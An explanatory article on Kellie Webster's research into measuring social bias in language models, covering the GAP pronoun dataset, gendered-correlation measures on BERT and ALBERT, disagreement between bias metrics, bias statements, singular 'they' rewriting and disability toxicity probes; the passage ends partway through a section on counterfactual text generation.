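# Kellie Webster on how to evaluate social bias in language models

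## Webster's work and the terms needed to follow it

Language models are computer programs that learn language patterns from very large collections of text. Along with grammar and facts, they learn assumptions about people, such as that a surgeon is probably a man. Researchers use the term social bias when such assumptions lead a system to serve some groups worse than others, and they have built a growing number of tests for it since the mid-2010s. Kellie Webster, a researcher at Google, helped write several of the early tests for gender bias.

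Judging from papers she wrote with others, Webster's position seems to be that developers should measure unintended associations separately from accuracy, because two models can be almost equally accurate and still differ widely in how much they rely on gender. Developers should use more than one test, and some of the tests should have the model carry out a task. Anyone who reports a bias should also say what harm they mean, and to whom.

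### A record with many co-authors

Webster came to the subject through a problem in linguistics. At the University of Sydney she worked on coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person or thing a pronoun or phrase refers to. In *Using Mention Accessibility to Improve Coreference Resolution*, Webster and Nothman (2016) tried to improve it with cues from cognitive theory. Her page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics, lists papers on the task from as early as 2013 (*Kellie Webster*). By 2018 she had moved to Google. The earliest paper on gender bias on the Anthology page is *Mind the GAP*, in which Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) released a collection of ambiguous pronouns with equal numbers of masculine and feminine examples.

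Webster's busiest year for work on bias was 2020. She contributed to work on machine translation and on Swedish and Russian possessives, and to a study of how models respond to mentions of disability. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT and ALBERT, two widely used models of the time. The more recent entries in Google Research's list of her publications, *Kellie Webster*, mostly concern question answering and models that cite a source for what they write.

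Webster has at least one co-author on every paper in the Anthology's list. She alone signed the blog post *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models* (Webster, 2020), published on 14 October 2020, which presents the BERT and ALBERT study to a general audience and lists her as a software engineer at Google Research. But its acknowledgements describe the research as joint work with seven colleagues. The views in these papers therefore belong to Webster and her co-authors together, and the publications do not separate her share from theirs.

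She also organised the first three editions of the Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, from 2019 to 2021, with Marta Costa-jussà, Christian Hardmeier and others. (Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) From 2020 the organisers asked every author for a bias statement, a passage on the harm at issue, and reviewers still assessed these statements at *The 3rd Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021). Webster left the committee before the next edition. In the preface to *The 4th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2022), her successors called her one of the main reasons for the workshop's success. Submissions rose to 33 that year, from 18 or 19 in each earlier year.

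On 15 July 2022 she returned as a speaker to give the opening keynote with Kevin Robinson, also of Google Research. The printed programme lists their names and a 45-minute slot but no title or abstract, so it is not a record of what they argued.

### Two stages of training, two places to test

The models in Webster's 2020 study are trained in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a program hides words in a large body of general text, such as Wikipedia, and the model learns to predict them. After filling in millions of these blanks, a model would learn to predict *scalpel* near *surgeon* without being taught the connection. It might also learn to predict *he* near *surgeon*, the kind of association Webster calls a gendered correlation.

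In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the general model further on examples of one job. For instance, a shop that wants to sort its mail into orders and complaints would train a pre-trained model on a few thousand letters that its staff have already sorted. The model keeps most of what it learned before, possibly including its associations with gender.

Developers fine-tune some models for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. In the sentence "The nurse told the patient that his shift was nearly over", the word *his* refers to the nurse, since nurses have shifts and patients do not. A model that strongly associates nursing with women may pick the patient instead. The task attracts people who study bias because the cause of such a mistake is easy to see.

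Testers can look for bias at either stage. An intrinsic measure examines the pre-trained model before anyone has adapted it to a task. A tester might give it "The surgeon took off ___ gloves" and compare the probabilities it assigns to *his* and *her*. An extrinsic, or downstream, measure examines behaviour on a task that people use the model for. To test a translation program, for example, a tester could check whether it makes a surgeon of unstated gender male whenever the target language requires a gender. Intrinsic tests are quick, and one result covers a model that may be used in many products, but they don't show whether the association ever affects what users see.

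### GAP: a first worked case

Webster's 2018 dataset GAP, short for "gendered ambiguous pronouns", is a slightly indirect extrinsic test. People rarely need pronoun resolution for its own sake, but translation and fact-extraction software depends on it. Webster and colleagues did not study how much such software would improve with better pronoun resolution.

They built GAP because the existing test collections could not show whether systems handled masculine and feminine pronouns equally well, or at least gave no one a reason to check. The standard collection was OntoNotes, a large body of general text in which annotators had marked which phrases refer to the same thing. Fewer than a quarter of the 2,000 or so gendered pronouns in its test portion are feminine, and less than a fifth in the portion used to train systems. In WikiCoref, a set of thirty annotated Wikipedia articles, the share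 is 12%. A single overall score on such text mostly reflects how well a system handles *he*, *him* and *his*.

Webster's team tested what was then the leading system on OntoNotes, a neural network that Kenton Lee and colleagues had published in 2017, on links between pronouns and names in that collection. It scored 63.4 out of 100 overall, with 68.9 on masculine pronouns and 51.9 on feminine ones. Only about a third of the pairs were feminine (1,095, against 2,091 masculine), so the lower score had less effect on the overall result.

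OntoNotes also contains far more easy cases, such as a name that simply recurs, than ambiguous pronouns, so a system could do well overall while failing on the hard ones. Other researchers had written ambiguous sentences by hand. Two such sets from 2018, WinoBias and WinoGender, do balance the genders, but their sentences concern people in various occupations. Webster's team wanted text that referred to people by name and that nobody had written as a test.

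They took their passages from Wikipedia, knowing that fewer than 15% of its biographies are about women. A program searched for passages with two names of the same gender and a pronoun that might refer to either, so that the pronoun's gender could not reveal which person it meant. In one passage, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's curling team and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". Grammatically, "she" could be either woman, but a reader settles on Fujisawa because people move *back* to where they have lived before.

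The raw search results contained nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. The team sampled more passages with feminine pronouns until the numbers matched, then had three people rate each of 8,604 passages. All three raters agreed on 73% of the passages, and two of the three agreed on another 25%. The team discarded the rest.

For many feminine pronouns, the raters answered that *both* names were correct, often because the article gave a woman's stage name as well as her married name. The team discarded these passages because they contain no real ambiguity, then removed masculine passages to restore the one-to-one balance between masculine and feminine. This left 4,454 passages with two names each, or 8,908 pronoun-name pairs. The right answer is the first of the two names in 1,979 passages, the second in 1,985 and neither in 490, so a system gains nothing by always guessing the same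 position.

### Comparing the scores

GAP uses a common measure called F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a hundred pronouns need to be matched to a name, and a system answers for sixty of them and gets forty-five right. Its precision is 75% (45 of 60), its recall is 45% (45 of 100) and its F1 is about 56%. Leaving many pronouns unresolved was a common weakness among the systems the team tried, which had been trained on OntoNotes.

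Webster and colleagues calculate F1 separately for masculine and feminine pronouns, then divide the feminine score by the masculine. A result of 1 means equal performance, and a lower result means the system does worse on feminine pronouns. For Lee's network on the GAP test set, the ratio is 60.0 / 67.7 = 0.89, so its feminine score is about 11% below its masculine one, a gap that the overall F1 of 64.0 does not show.

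| System | Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | Feminine / masculine | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's neural network (2017) | 67.7 | 60.0 | 0.89 | 64.0 |
| Grammatical-role rule | 69.4 | 64.4 | 0.93 | 66.9 |
| The same rule plus the page address | 72.3 | 68.8 | 0.95 | 70.6 |

The second row shows the 66.9% that the paper's abstract gives as the best result. It comes from a simple rule. If the pronoun is the subject or direct object of its clause, the rule chooses the nearest name with the same role. Otherwise, it chooses the name closest in the structure of the sentence. In the third row, the rule can also use the address of the Wikipedia page, which often contains the name of the person the article is about. Webster and coauthors treat this as a separate task.

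So a hand-written rule was more accurate than a leading neural network and came closer to equal treatment. Webster and her coauthors warn against a strict comparison, because the network had learned from OntoNotes annotations that the rule did not use, while they had designed the rule knowing how GAP's pronouns are ambiguous. Still, the result doesn't fit the expectation that a fairer system will be less accurate.

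The system itself may be less responsible for a ratio like 0.89 than it seems. The team also tested a program that picks a name from the passage at random, without regard to gender. On the development set, a second portion of GAP for use while building systems, this program scored 43.6 on masculine pronouns and 39.3 on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.90. Lee's network had a ratio of 0.92 on the same portion. The team attributes the random program's gap to passages with feminine pronouns, which tend to mention more people and so offer more wrong answers. When the team restricted the choice to the two annotated names, the random program's ratio rose to 1.06 and the grammatical rule's reached 1.00.

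A low ratio on GAP is therefore good evidence that a system does worse on text about women. It is weaker evidence that the system has learned a preference for men, because part of the gap comes from the way Wikipedia articles about women are written. Someone who relies on the output may not care about the cause, but a developer looking for a remedy needs to know it. The team presented GAP as an answer to "the measurement problem behind the bias" and left the causes for others to work out.

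The same results show the risk of relying on one collection, since a system's gender gap can change in size or even direction on another. Lee's network had the widest gap of the four existing systems on OntoNotes, with a ratio of 0.75, and the narrowest on GAP's development set. An older rule-based system did better on feminine pronouns in OntoNotes (1.12) but clearly worse on them in GAP (0.82).

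### What became of the test

Systems soon beat the 2018 scores. In 2019, the first gender bias workshop ran a public competition on GAP that drew 263 teams, and the winning entry came close to parity between the genders. According to the organisers' summary on *Kellie Webster*, the systems they reviewed made effective use of BERT, released the year before.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, credit GAP with realistic text and a fairer balance than its predecessors, but object that all of the text comes from Wikipedia and that it covers only two genders. They also counted which words appear near which pronouns, and found that *president* and *commander* still appear more often near masculine pronouns, and *nurse* and *secretary* near feminine ones. Although GAP has equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, the surrounding sentences still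 contain stereotypes that a system could use as a shortcut to the right name.

Newer models have nearly closed the gender gap that GAP measures. In *DR.GAP*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and found a difference between the genders of only 0.6 on GAP, compared with 40.4 on WinoBias and 28.2 on WinoGender. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B showed a similar pattern. The measures are not all on the same scale, but that alone can't explain so large a contrast. Gender differences also persist in pronoun resolution more generally. *Correct-Detect* (2025) found that language models were less accurate on sentences with female pronouns and names, while people scored about the same for both genders (49% and 53%). The human scores make it less likely that the female sentences were simply harder, a doubt that remains about GAP's own ratio.

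GAP and the two Wino tests probably give different results because they measure different things. GAP compares average performance on masculine and feminine pronouns in ordinary encyclopedia text, where a stereotype seldom points to the wrong name. The Wino sentences are written to test whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. A model that is very good at reading Wikipedia can pass GAP and still treat a mechanic as a man when the sentence allows it.

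## Why different measures of bias disagree

GPT-4o treats men and women almost equally on GAP but very differently on WinoBias. Webster and colleagues found similar disagreement in 2020, when they ran four measures of gendered correlation on the same BERT and ALBERT models. Even though they counted only two genders, a model could rank best on one measure and worst on another.

### What each measure computes

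Three of the measures test a model on a task. The fourth, DisCo, tests the pre-trained model directly.

The first task is coreference resolution. The team used OntoNotes to train a small classifier on top of each model, then tested it on WinoGender, where every sentence mentions a person by profession, another person, and a pronoun that could refer to either. For each profession, they compared how likely the model was to link *she* to it with the share of women in that job in US labour statistics.

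The result is a Pearson correlation, *r*, between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that the model links *she* to jobs roughly in line with how many women do them. A value of zero means there is no such trend, which Webster's blog post explains suggests that the model relies on something else, such as sentence structure. But *r* measures how regular the trend is, not how large. A model that is only very slightly more likely to use *she* for nurses than for mechanics could still score close to 1.

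The second task comes from STS-B, a benchmark in which a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The team took sentences that begin with "A man" or "A woman" and replaced the person with a profession to make the second sentence of each pair. For example, the model compares "A man is walking" with "A nurse is walking", then compares "A woman is walking" with the same nurse sentence. The score is the correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the share of women in the profession, and zero again means no trend.

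Bias-in-Bios, or Bios, uses real biographies from the web, and the model has to name each person's profession. The true positive rate for female surgeons, for example, is the share of them that the model correctly labels as surgeons. The team calculated the gap between the women's and men's rates for every profession and fitted a line to show how the gap changes with the share of women in the profession. They report the slope of that line because the correlation barely differed between models, at about 0.7 for each. A slope of 0.3 means that a ten-point increase in the percentage of women in a profession is associated with a three-point shift in the gap. A slope of zero means the gap doesn't depend on the share of women, though a model could still label women correctly less often than men by the same amount in every profession.

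DisCo has fourteen templates with two slots, such as "[PERSON] likes to [BLANK]". The team fill the first slot from a word list and keep the model's top three suggestions for the second. The Names version uses first names that belong to one gender more than 80% of the time in US records, and the Terms version uses gendered nouns such as *the poetess*. The team then use a statistical test to check whether the model supplies a word significantly more often for one gender.

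Here is one such decision, with invented numbers. Suppose the list holds 50 female and 50 male names, and the model supplies *art* for 22 of the female names and 4 of the male ones. If gender made no difference, we would expect 13 of each, and 37 of each without *art*. All four counts are off by 9, so the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences divided by the expected counts, is

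χ² = 2 × 9²/13 + 2 × 9²/37 ≈ 16.8.

At the usual significance level of 0.05, one test in twenty gives a false positive when there is no real difference. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For a hundred tests, the level becomes 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which requires a chi-squared of about 12.1. *Art* exceeds this threshold, so it counts as gendered. A word supplied for 14 female and 4 male names would reach only 6.8, which would be significant in a single test but not after correcting for a hundred.

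The DisCo score is the average number of words per template that pass the significance test, so zero means that none did. When the team grouped the names and nouns randomly instead of by gender, the score was never above 0.1. However, the score has no natural maximum, and longer word lists make smaller differences significant, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which list was used.

### Four models, several rankings

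The team's results for the public versions of the models are below. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | ALBERT Base | ALBERT Large | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (*r*) | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| STS-B (*r*) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Bios (slope) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| DisCo (Names) | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| DisCo (Terms) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
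| Coreference accuracy (F1) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The two ALBERT models have correlations of 0.28 and 0.50 but are equally accurate at coreference, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

Whether ALBERT or BERT looks less biased depends on the measure. ALBERT has slightly lower DisCo scores overall but does worse on STS-B and Bios. ALBERT Large has the lowest DisCo scores and the highest coreference correlation. BERT Large has the highest score on DisCo (Terms) and the lowest on STS-B and Bios. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, but the coreference gap between the ALBERT models is not. Webster and her co-authors concluded that they could not recommend any architecture or size as the safest.

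### Two remedies that moved the scores apart

The team then tried to reduce the correlations in two ways. The first was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so weakens the associations the network forms between words. Developers normally use it to stop a model from memorising its training data. The second was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the gender swapped, so that "the man who pioneered the church" also appears as "the woman who pioneered the church".

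| Measure | BERT Large: original | More dropout | Augmentation | ALBERT Large: original | More dropout | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (*r*) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| STS-B (*r*) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Bios (slope) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DisCo (Names) | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| DisCo (Terms) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

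(The paper gives ALBERT Large's original Bios slope as 0.37 in one place and 0.36 in another.)

In ALBERT Large, extra dropout cut the coreference correlation by more than half, while DisCo (Names) rose from 3.1 to 3.9. Webster and her coauthors write that correlations fell on every measure except DisCo, but the Bios slope was also unchanged. In BERT Large, augmentation almost eliminated the gendered words on DisCo (Terms) but barely changed DisCo (Names).

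Webster and colleagues partly explain the disagreement. A model with no concept of gender would, by definition, score zero on coreference, STS-B and DisCo. Bios instead tests for equal performance. If people write about female and male surgeons differently, a model may need to know that to recognise both, and making it ignore gender might not help. They also found errors in the Bios labels, which a program had assigned, and caution against reading too much into its results.

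The gap between Terms and Names probably comes from the word lists. The augmentation swapped gendered nouns and pronouns, and the measures that improved most draw on the same list, which contains no first names. To test whether the effect could spread to other names, the team replaced names beginning with A to M and tested the model on names from N to Z. With replacements of random gender, the best of three variants, the DisCo score fell from 3.9 to 1.2 on the first half of the alphabet and from 2.5 to 2.0 on the second. The team sees this as a sign that the model was losing some general association with gender, though the effect on unseen names is modest. They do not explain the rise in ALBERT's DisCo scores.

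### Why they wanted tasks and kept DisCo

The team worried that a model would answer from what it had learned about gender and neglect the evidence it was given. Only testing a model on a task can show whether this happens, and different tasks create different opportunities for it. Webster says that for an application that handles texts about male nurses, for example, a low WinoGender score would be a good reason to choose a model. She also wants any deployed model to undergo rigorous testing that "considers the many ways it will be used".

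Intrinsic tests can still be useful. Earlier ones required testers to choose in advance which bias to look for, whereas DisCo lets the model supply any word. It found *art* and *music* as gendered subjects of study, and *cook* and *read* as gendered activities. Webster and her co-authors call its score "a descriptive value" and compare it to the spot checks that people do by hand. Used this way, DisCo can suggest what to test next, and it matters less that it ranks models differently from other measures.

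Changing a model before fine-tuning can change how it later behaves on a task. Fine-tuning on STS-B brought gendered correlations back, but less so in the versions of BERT Large that had received extra dropout or augmentation. However, four models are too few to show whether an intrinsic score can predict a model's behaviour on a task.

### Do intrinsic scores predict behaviour on tasks?

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) used hundreds of models to study word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word by one fixed list of numbers. WEAT, the usual intrinsic test for embeddings, measures, for instance, whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. The team raised and lowered the bias in the embeddings, then checked whether bias in coreference and hate-speech detection systems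 rose and fell with it. They found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. The closest match was in coreference, and only for one of the two kinds of embedding.

Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with words taken from the task tests. WEAT then correlated moderately to highly with WinoBias, but hardly at all with bias in hate-speech detection. When the WEAT score was zero, WinoBias still showed a difference of about 0.1 in F1.

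Newer models are just as sensitive to the choice of text. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, measured how much gender information they could extract from a model's internal representations. The amount extracted from biographies accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of bias on a biography task, while the amount extracted from WinoBias sentences accounted for 2.5%. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that two templates that supposedly carry no meaning of their own, "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", gave slightly negatively correlated results. Their advice is nevertheless close to Webster's. They recommend combining an intrinsic test that does not rely on embeddings, such as DisCo, with tests on real tasks.

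The best evidence that intrinsic bias and task bias are correlated comes from *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple. They object that earlier studies used different formulas for the two. They applied a single formula to four large models, first as each model continued WinoBias sentences and then as it answered multiple-choice questions about them. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

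These results conflict less than they seem to. The high correlation means that a model which associates nurses with women when it continues a sentence also does so when it answers a question. But the team calculated each correlation within a single model, so it doesn't show whether the most biased model on one test is also the most biased on another. The size of the bias can also change between tasks. In the largest Llama 3 model the team tested, average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the model answered questions, although the pattern across occupations remained. An intrinsic test may therefore be a fair guide to which stereotypes will appear in a closely related task without reliably predicting how strong they will be.

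A model's associations may not predict its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight current models to guess a person's social status from a Chilean surname, then had them score applicants whose records differed only in the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames a probability of "high status" 62 percentage points higher than common ones, yet scored the applicants practically the same. Across the eight models, the strength of the association did not reliably predict favouritism (*r* = 0.20, *p* = 0.63), but the sample was small and most of the models showed almost no favouritism to predict. The study still shows that a model can hold a strong association without acting on it.

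### Task tests disagree with each other too

If intrinsic tests are unreliable, evaluators can test models on tasks instead, but many task tests are artificial. One popular benchmark includes a question about whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, which few people ask a chatbot. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, call such tests "trick tests" and propose an alternative called RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects". Kevin Robinson, a co-author, gave the 2022 workshop keynote with Webster.

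The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, short profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for learners of English. The team scored all of them in three ways: distance from an even split, overall lean towards one gender, and agreement with stereotypes. Across seven models, the rankings from the standard test and the realistic tasks had an average correlation of 0.12, with individual correlations ranging from −0.39 to 0.57.

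A model's bias on one realistic task barely predicted its bias on another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 across nine models. The team left two of the nine out of the standard test because they had no word probabilities for them. Replacing a bad benchmark with one good one may therefore not be enough, because a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write skewed language exercises. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, and Lum and her co-authors did not study effects on actual readers. Still, the result fits Webster's advice to test for the many ways people will use a model better than it fits relying on a single score.

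Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of model behaviour on ten recent models. Eight detected gender bias, but they disagreed on which models had more of it. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance.

Even the direction of the bias varied by task. The models favoured women when choosing between equally qualified candidates, but followed the usual male stereotypes when describing imaginary people or resolving pronouns. A company could correct one of these biases without changing the other.

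Noise explains part of the disagreement, since each test had only 12 to 40 items and most ranked the models inconsistently between one half of their items and the other. To check, Guey and his co-authors added six weaker models, which differed more from the rest. Several tests then gave more consistent rankings across their two halves, but the tests still did not agree with one another. This suggests that they measure different things, though the check left out the two most consistent tests and the study could have missed weak agreement.

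### Room for selective reporting

One objection to using many measures is that a developer can run them all and publish only the flattering results. The maker of ALBERT Large, for example, could report its DisCo scores and leave out its coreference results. Delobelle and colleagues ask whether someone could hide bias by picking the "right" templates, and they worry that companies will present a good score as proof that a model is unbiased.

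Neither the 2020 paper nor the blog post addresses this objection. The paper reports all its measures, including those that got worse, though its dropout figures are the best from a search over several settings. In the blog post, Webster says she discusses only one of the tests, WinoGender, so readers learn that dropout reduced gendered correlations in BERT and ALBERT but not that ALBERT's DisCo scores went up. The team advises picking the configuration with the fewest correlations among those accurate enough for the task, but with ALBERT, someone must first decide which measure to use.

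Orgad and Belinkov reply that the risk is greater with few measures. They reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that a third reported no task-based measure. Most of the others reported three or fewer, usually without explaining why they chose them. They ask researchers either to report many measures or to justify their choice by the harm involved. In a program that screens job applications, for example, overlooking qualified women may matter more than letting through a few unqualified men.

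A justification is more convincing if it comes before the results. Abdullah X chose his models, prompts, analysis plan and threshold for a negligible effect in advance. Guey and colleagues set their scoring rules before scoring anything. One of the ten tests was their own, so they also repeated the ranking analysis without it, and agreement was still no better than chance.

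## Binary gender, word lists and naming the harm

Developers who justify their choice of bias tests by the harm involved must first say what that harm is. Webster helped write guidance on this for the 2020 Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing. The guidance is also relevant to her own studies, because most of them sort people into men and women before measuring anything.

### What a bias statement should contain

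In *How to Write a Bias Statement* (2021), Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues distinguish two types of harm. An allocational harm occurs when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as when recruitment software trained only on men's records ranks women below similarly qualified men. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Representational harms include stereotypes and worse performance for some users, such as the gap between masculine and feminine pronouns in GAP.

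Authors should say which behaviour they consider harmful, how and to whom, and which values lead them to that view. They should also look for weaknesses in their definition of bias, such as injustices it overlooks or assumptions that do not always hold.

The guidance includes good and bad examples. The bad one is only that biased word embeddings can lead to biased systems and "contribute to social injustice". One good example is that coreference systems harm non-binary and transgender people, by erasing or excluding them, if their labels treat gender as "fixed, immutable, and binary". Another is that filters that rate African-American English as more toxic than mainstream American English stigmatise the dialect and may drive its speakers out of online discussions. The bad example is too vague to dispute, but a critic could dispute either of the good ones, for instance by showing that the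 filter drives nobody away.

In 2020 the workshop gave each paper one reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences, who paid particular attention to the statement. The organisers still required a statement in 2025, according to the workshop's web page for that year, *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (GeBNLP). *Call for Papers* (Basta, 2026), the first announcement of the next edition, does not mention the statement but encourages authors to "go beyond binary gender definitions".

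### A binary study that avoids the word "bias"

Webster and colleagues restricted their 2020 study of BERT and ALBERT to binary gender, and their word lists label every entry male or female. They wrote about gendered correlations and avoided the terms "gender bias" and "fairness", except when describing earlier work, because they considered societal bias and fairness "nuanced, subjective, and culturally-specific".

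The narrower term has a practical advantage. People who disagree about fairness can still count whether a model supplies *cook* more often for women than for men, and agree on the result. But the count does not show who is worse off. Webster and colleagues are concerned that social stereotypes could affect a model's decisions, though they do not say which people this would harm or how.

The two positions are compatible as long as the study's conclusions go no further than its measurements. Hardmeier and colleagues do not rule out binary studies, and the full bias statement they offer as a model, from a paper on word embeddings, is about stereotypes of men and women. They want authors to recognise the binary assumption and consider what it leaves out, and Webster and colleagues at least state theirs openly.

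A developer who uses the scores to choose a model could pick one that does the kind of harm the guidance describes. A model that treated every singular *they* as a grammatical mistake could still score a perfect zero on all four measures, because none of them depends on how a model handles the word.

Webster and colleagues say that their method could include neutral terms. DisCo works with any number of labels, so a tester could add *the person* as a third group. A list with neutral terms would also let the augmentation program produce sentences such as "the person who pioneered the church". But other parts of the study would need more than a longer list. The coreference and sentence-similarity scores compare a model's behaviour with the share of women in each profession, which cannot represent a third group. DisCo also uses only first names that mostly belong to one gender, which excludes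 names shared more evenly between genders.

### Rewriting sentences with singular *they*

Webster soon co-wrote a study that did include a third option. Many non-binary people, whose gender is not simply male or female, use *they* as a singular pronoun. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that rewrites sentences about a man or a woman using singular *they*. The program changes "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" to "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up".

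Replacing words from a list is not enough. *Her* becomes *their* in "This is her pen" but *them* in "This pen belongs to her". Verbs are harder. In the fireman sentence, *grows* must change to *grow* because its subject, *he*, becomes *they*, while *is* stays the same because its subject is *dream*.

A neural network could learn these distinctions from pairs of sentences, one gendered and one neutral, but few such pairs exist. The team therefore made their own. They began with 100 million sentences from Wikipedia and kept the 15 million that contained either masculine or feminine pronouns but not both. An algorithm then rewrote each sentence in three steps:

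1. It replaced *he* and *she* with *they*, and words such as *fireman* with neutral equivalents.
2. It analysed the grammar of the sentence to find the verbs whose subject was *he* or *she*, and made them plural.
3. Where a pronoun had two possible replacements, it tried both and kept the version that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, found more probable.

The team trained a network on the resulting pairs. They also added sentences that needed no change and copies with the gender swapped, and both additions improved the results.

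For the test, people prepared 500 sentence pairs, drawn equally from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes, with as many feminine as masculine examples from each. The team measured the word error rate, roughly the number of words someone would have to correct divided by the length of the text. Leaving every sentence unchanged gives a rate of 12.40%, since most words need no rewriting. The algorithm reduced this to 0.63% and the network to 0.99%.

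The network's slightly higher error rate is a little misleading, because nearly half of its mistakes involved things like spaces, emojis and symbols, whereas almost three-quarters of the algorithm's involved pronouns and verbs. In "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", for example, the algorithm changed *sings* but missed *dances*. Both made more mistakes on feminine sentences, partly because *her* is ambiguous and partly because about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine.

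These results show that a program can write singular *they* grammatically, but they are much weaker evidence of how well language technology serves non-binary people. The team excluded sentences about more than one person, where *they* is most likely to confuse a reader, and warns against using the model on text that hasn't been filtered this way. The task also starts from sentences written with *he* or *she*, so it does not test whether a model understands *they* in someone else's writing or keeps using it for a person who has asked for it.

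Sun and colleagues want people to be able to choose their own pronouns, and they call it an "anti-goal" for a system to infer someone's pronouns without being told. They do not present *they* as the correct form for everyone, and they expect models to learn newer forms such as *ze* as well.

### Looking beyond lists of professions

A second weakness of word lists is that a test can only find problems with the words somebody thought to include. Gonen and Webster (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, tried to avoid this weakness when they looked for gender errors in Google Translate. They took sentences from a Reddit forum about careers that mentioned one person of unstated gender. They used BERT to generate other words for that person, such as *nurse* in place of *counselor*. If the translation switched from masculine to feminine,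 the program flagged the pair of sentences.

They made 40,160 pairs from 4,016 sentences, and the program flagged between 592 and 1,012 of them, depending on the target language (French, German, Spanish or Russian). Human checkers accepted only a tenth to a third of these. Many of the others were false alarms caused by grammar. For example, *victime* is feminine in French even when the victim is a man. The genuine cases included familiar stereotypes about nurses and mechanics. They also included *fighter*, a word missing from earlier lists of professions, which the system associated with men. In a random sample of the pairs the program had not flagged, nearly every translation was masculine.

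The choice of words was now open, but the program still classed every translation as masculine or feminine. A later Google test, *MiTTenS*, has the same limit. Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues (2024) used it to test translation in 26 languages and found that every system did worse on passages that required *she* than on those that required *he*. They say they do not consider harms to people who express a non-binary identity.

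The harm is easier to name in Webster's work on disability. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective, a Google tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. A website that moderated comments with these scores could therefore delete harmless remarks by disabled people, who are more likely than others to mention disability. This could also leave readers with fewer chances to read about disability.

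In a broader test, the team replaced *he* or *she* in 1,000 Reddit sentences with 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that US organisations recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the toxicity score by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.057 for phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person". Some disabilities had larger effects than the average, even with recommended phrases. The scores probably rise because of the contexts in which these words appear. In a large collection of online comments, those about mental illness mentioned homelessness, guns and drugs unusually often, and annotators had labelled 21% of them toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The team acknowledged that people dispute the phrases, and urged developers to involve disability communities in deciding what to fix. Like the 2020 study of BERT, the paper left non-binary pronouns to future work.

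### Removing an identity from a text

Two years later, Webster and another group at Google had a language model write the test sentences. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022), they started with real comments that mentioned a religion, a sexual orientation or transgender people, and that at least nine in ten annotators had judged harmless. They used the model to rewrite each comment without the identity, to see whether Perspective scored this counterfactual as less toxic. A large drop would suggest that mentioning the identity had raised the original score.

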